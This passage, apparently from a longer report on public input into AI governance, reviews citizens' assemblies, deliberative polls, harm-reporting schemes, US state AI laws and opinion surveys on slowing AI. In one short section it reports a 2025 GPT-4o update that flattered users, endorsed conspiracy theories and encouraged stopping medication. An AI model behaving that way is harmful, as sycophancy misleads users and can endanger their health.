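The follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), contains about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 questions. Participants wrote many of the criteria. In a test, 982 people preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria show why people disagree, which a simple vote does not. But Hitzig and colleagues released the criteria as a research tool, and OpenAI is not bound by them.

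### Complaints after release

Unsolicited complaints from users have changed a released model faster than any of these exercises did. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make this kind of influence systematic. People would report bad experiences with an AI system, and whoever ran the scheme would look for patterns in the reports, having decided in advance which ones required action. American health agencies already collect reports of vaccine side effects similarly. Such a scheme could catch problems that affect few people or are too dull to spread on social media.

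Schemes for reporting AI harms let the public, rather than the company, choose what to raise. But people can report harm only after it has happened, which is too late to prevent an irreversible accident. If the company runs the scheme, it also decides how to respond to the reports.

### How to build it, but not whether

Obsolete calls exercises like Anthropic's "little more than dressed up 'market research'", because they ask people how they would adjust AI but never whether it should exist. The exercises' designs support this criticism. Anthropic's researchers deleted statements that could not be implemented through a constitution, such as one saying that the AI should report illegal activity. They would presumably also have deleted a statement that Anthropic should not build the model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their work did not cover companies' organisational or governance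 decisions and might distract people from them.

The companies have replied mostly in general terms. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's public exercises as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how companies shape its behaviour. Amodei wrote in September 2026, as quoted by Obsolete, that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Neither statement offers to let the public decide whether to develop more powerful models.

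A company could make the better argument that governments should decide whether developers stop, because governments can bind all of them. If 1,000 people told Anthropic to stop, only Anthropic would stop. That is a good reason not to settle the matter by company survey, but it does little to justify companies continuing as though the public had already agreed.

Abiri accepts that Anthropic is unusually open about its intentions but argues that transparency does not amount to authorisation. Publishing a constitution lets people read the rules but gives them no power over whoever wrote them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) adds that a system can behave well and still lack legitimacy. Abiri considers a system legitimate when the people under its power accept that power as rightful. He argues that company procedures can make the rules fairer but cannot justify the company being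 the one to make them. His example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about what people may post.

Abiri wants recognised public institutions to set the important rules, explain them in ways that local people find credible, and let people challenge them before an impartial reviewer. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a "People's AI Constitution Council" but leaves its precise form open. Because Abiri's definition of legitimacy depends on what people believe, a company might meet it through good publicity. None of the company exercises passes the harder test of whether the public can overrule the company.

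### Assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar, but it surveys people before and after the discussion to see how their opinions change.

In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator and health researchers ran two citizens' juries with 36 people in total. Each jury spent five days hearing from experts on whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or easier to explain. Most jurors chose accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, but they cared more about explanations in hiring and criminal justice. The regulator drew on this finding in its 2020 guidance, which tells organisations to consider the setting when they decide how to explain an AI decision.

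Meta paid for a much larger deliberative poll in October 2023. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. Most participants in each country were willing to let chatbots seem human and use past conversations, as long as users knew about it. The share of American participants who thought AI had a positive effect rose slightly after the discussions.

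Belgium convened 60 residents to discuss AI over three weekends in early 2024, when it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. The panel delivered its messages to European leaders that spring. But EU negotiators had already agreed on the main AI law in December 2023, so the panel could at most influence later policy and how governments applied the law.

| Attempt | Who chose the question | Who took part | How far things had gone | Was the result binding? |
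|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and its partner | 1,002 Americans | Claude was already on the market | No, but Anthropic adopted one principle |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | The Model Spec already existed | No, OpenAI's reviewers decided |
| British juries, 2019 | A regulator and health researchers | 36 residents | The guidance was not yet final | No, but the regulator used the findings |
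| Meta's deliberative poll, 2023 | Meta and Stanford | About 1,500 people in four countries | Chatbots were already in wide use | No |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | The Belgian government | 60 residents | The EU had agreed its AI law | No |

The British juries had the fewest participants but probably the clearest influence, because they answered a narrow question before the regulator finished its work. None of the five attempts could have stopped a company from training or releasing a model.

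The 150 members of an earlier assembly, France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, produced a more ambitious list of 149 proposals in June 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit the proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly as regulations. By March 2021, according to the French news site Reporterre, the government had adopted about 10% of them intact, weakened 37% and rejected 53%. The government claimed a much better record by counting measures it had adopted in part. The members gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

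In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 citizens to propose a voting system. It had promised beforehand to put their choice to a referendum, a narrower commitment that it could not easily escape. In 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the proposal, short of the 60% the government had required, so it did not become law. Voters still decided the outcome under a rule that everyone knew in advance. A government could make the same promise about a limit on AI training.

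### What state laws let outsiders see or stop

Elected legislatures can give outsiders power that a company cannot withdraw, and in the United States the states have acted before Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents to the emergency office, which is a small step towards the system that Dai and colleagues propose. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not require developers to get the state's permission to train or release a model.

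New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, giving outsiders a legal ground for stopping a release. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a text closer to California's. It gives outsiders more information but omits the ban.

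An Illinois law passed in August 2025 forbids anyone to offer therapy by AI in the state, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law lets a public agency stop this use of a model, but not the model's training.

Voters can replace the legislators who wrote these laws, but they have no such power over a company's reviewers. The federal government may still weaken the laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

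### Surveys on slowing down or banning superintelligence

Surveys reach more people than assemblies and suggest that much of the public would prefer more caution.

| Survey | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, United States, July 2023 | Whether to slow down or speed up AI development | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| YouGov for ControlAI, Britain, January 2025 | Whether to outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
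| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, United States, April and May 2025 | Whether to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop as fast as possible |
| Future of Life Institute, United States, September and October 2025 | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

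Advocacy groups that favour restrictions commissioned three of these surveys. Gallup's partner is a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, so the Gallup result helps confirm that many people would accept slower progress, though it does not show that they want a ban.

The 64% also combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe with people who would never accept it, and the two groups would disagree as soon as someone claimed to have proved it safe. None of the questions asked people to weigh a specific risk against a specific benefit, such as a cure for a disease. All four surveys predate the incidents of July 2026.

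In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Unlike the company exercises, the statement starts with the question of whether to build superintelligence. But it does not specify which public has to agree, how large a majority is enough or who would count the votes, and a survey could be worded to produce almost any answer.

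### Speed, expertise, manipulation and borders

The board of residents in Cambridge took five months to report on genetic engineering, while OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. No assembly could have managed that pause, but one could have decided beforehand what OpenAI must prove before restarting, and left engineers to apply the rule. A permanent body would also save time. Since 2019 the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a standing council of 24 citizens chosen by lot. The council, rather than the people in power, picks subjects for temporary assemblies. The regional parliament must discuss the assemblies' recommendations and explain why it rejects any of them.

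Lack of expertise is a more serious problem when people answer quickly and alone. OpenAI points out that its participants gave preferences on specific questions and did not necessarily consider wider effects, such as the use of AI for large-scale targeted political persuasion. Briefings and discussion can help, as they did for the British juries. Specialists could estimate the chance of a disaster, and the assembly could decide what chance is acceptable.

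Results are easier to manipulate when anyone can participate. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on internet regulation and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign paid for by the broadband industry. Choosing participants by lot and checking their identities prevents this kind of mass fake participation.

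Organisers can still influence the people they have chosen. Anthropic's researchers wrote 21 statements to start the voting and based seven of them on ideas in the company's own constitution, though they doubt that this affected the result. To limit such influence, organisers could have experts with opposing views approve the briefing materials and could publish everything that participants see. Anthropic and OpenAI have released data from their exercises, so outsiders can at least check the analysis.

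Public input is hardest to design across national borders. Abiri notes that people in dozens of countries use Claude, while a team in San Francisco determined its values. OpenAI included people from 19 countries, a wider range than Anthropic did, but about a third of its participants lived in the United States and all had to read English. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change used a lottery weighted by population to choose 100 people from around the world. The assembly's recommendations went to the United Nations climate talks, but no government had to follow them.

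For now, a worldwide assembly can represent the people who bear the risk but cannot enforce its decision. An American assembly backed by Congress could bind OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would leave out most of those people and have no authority over a Chinese developer. Several countries could put the same question to separate assemblies and write the limits they agreed on into a treaty, but this would take years.
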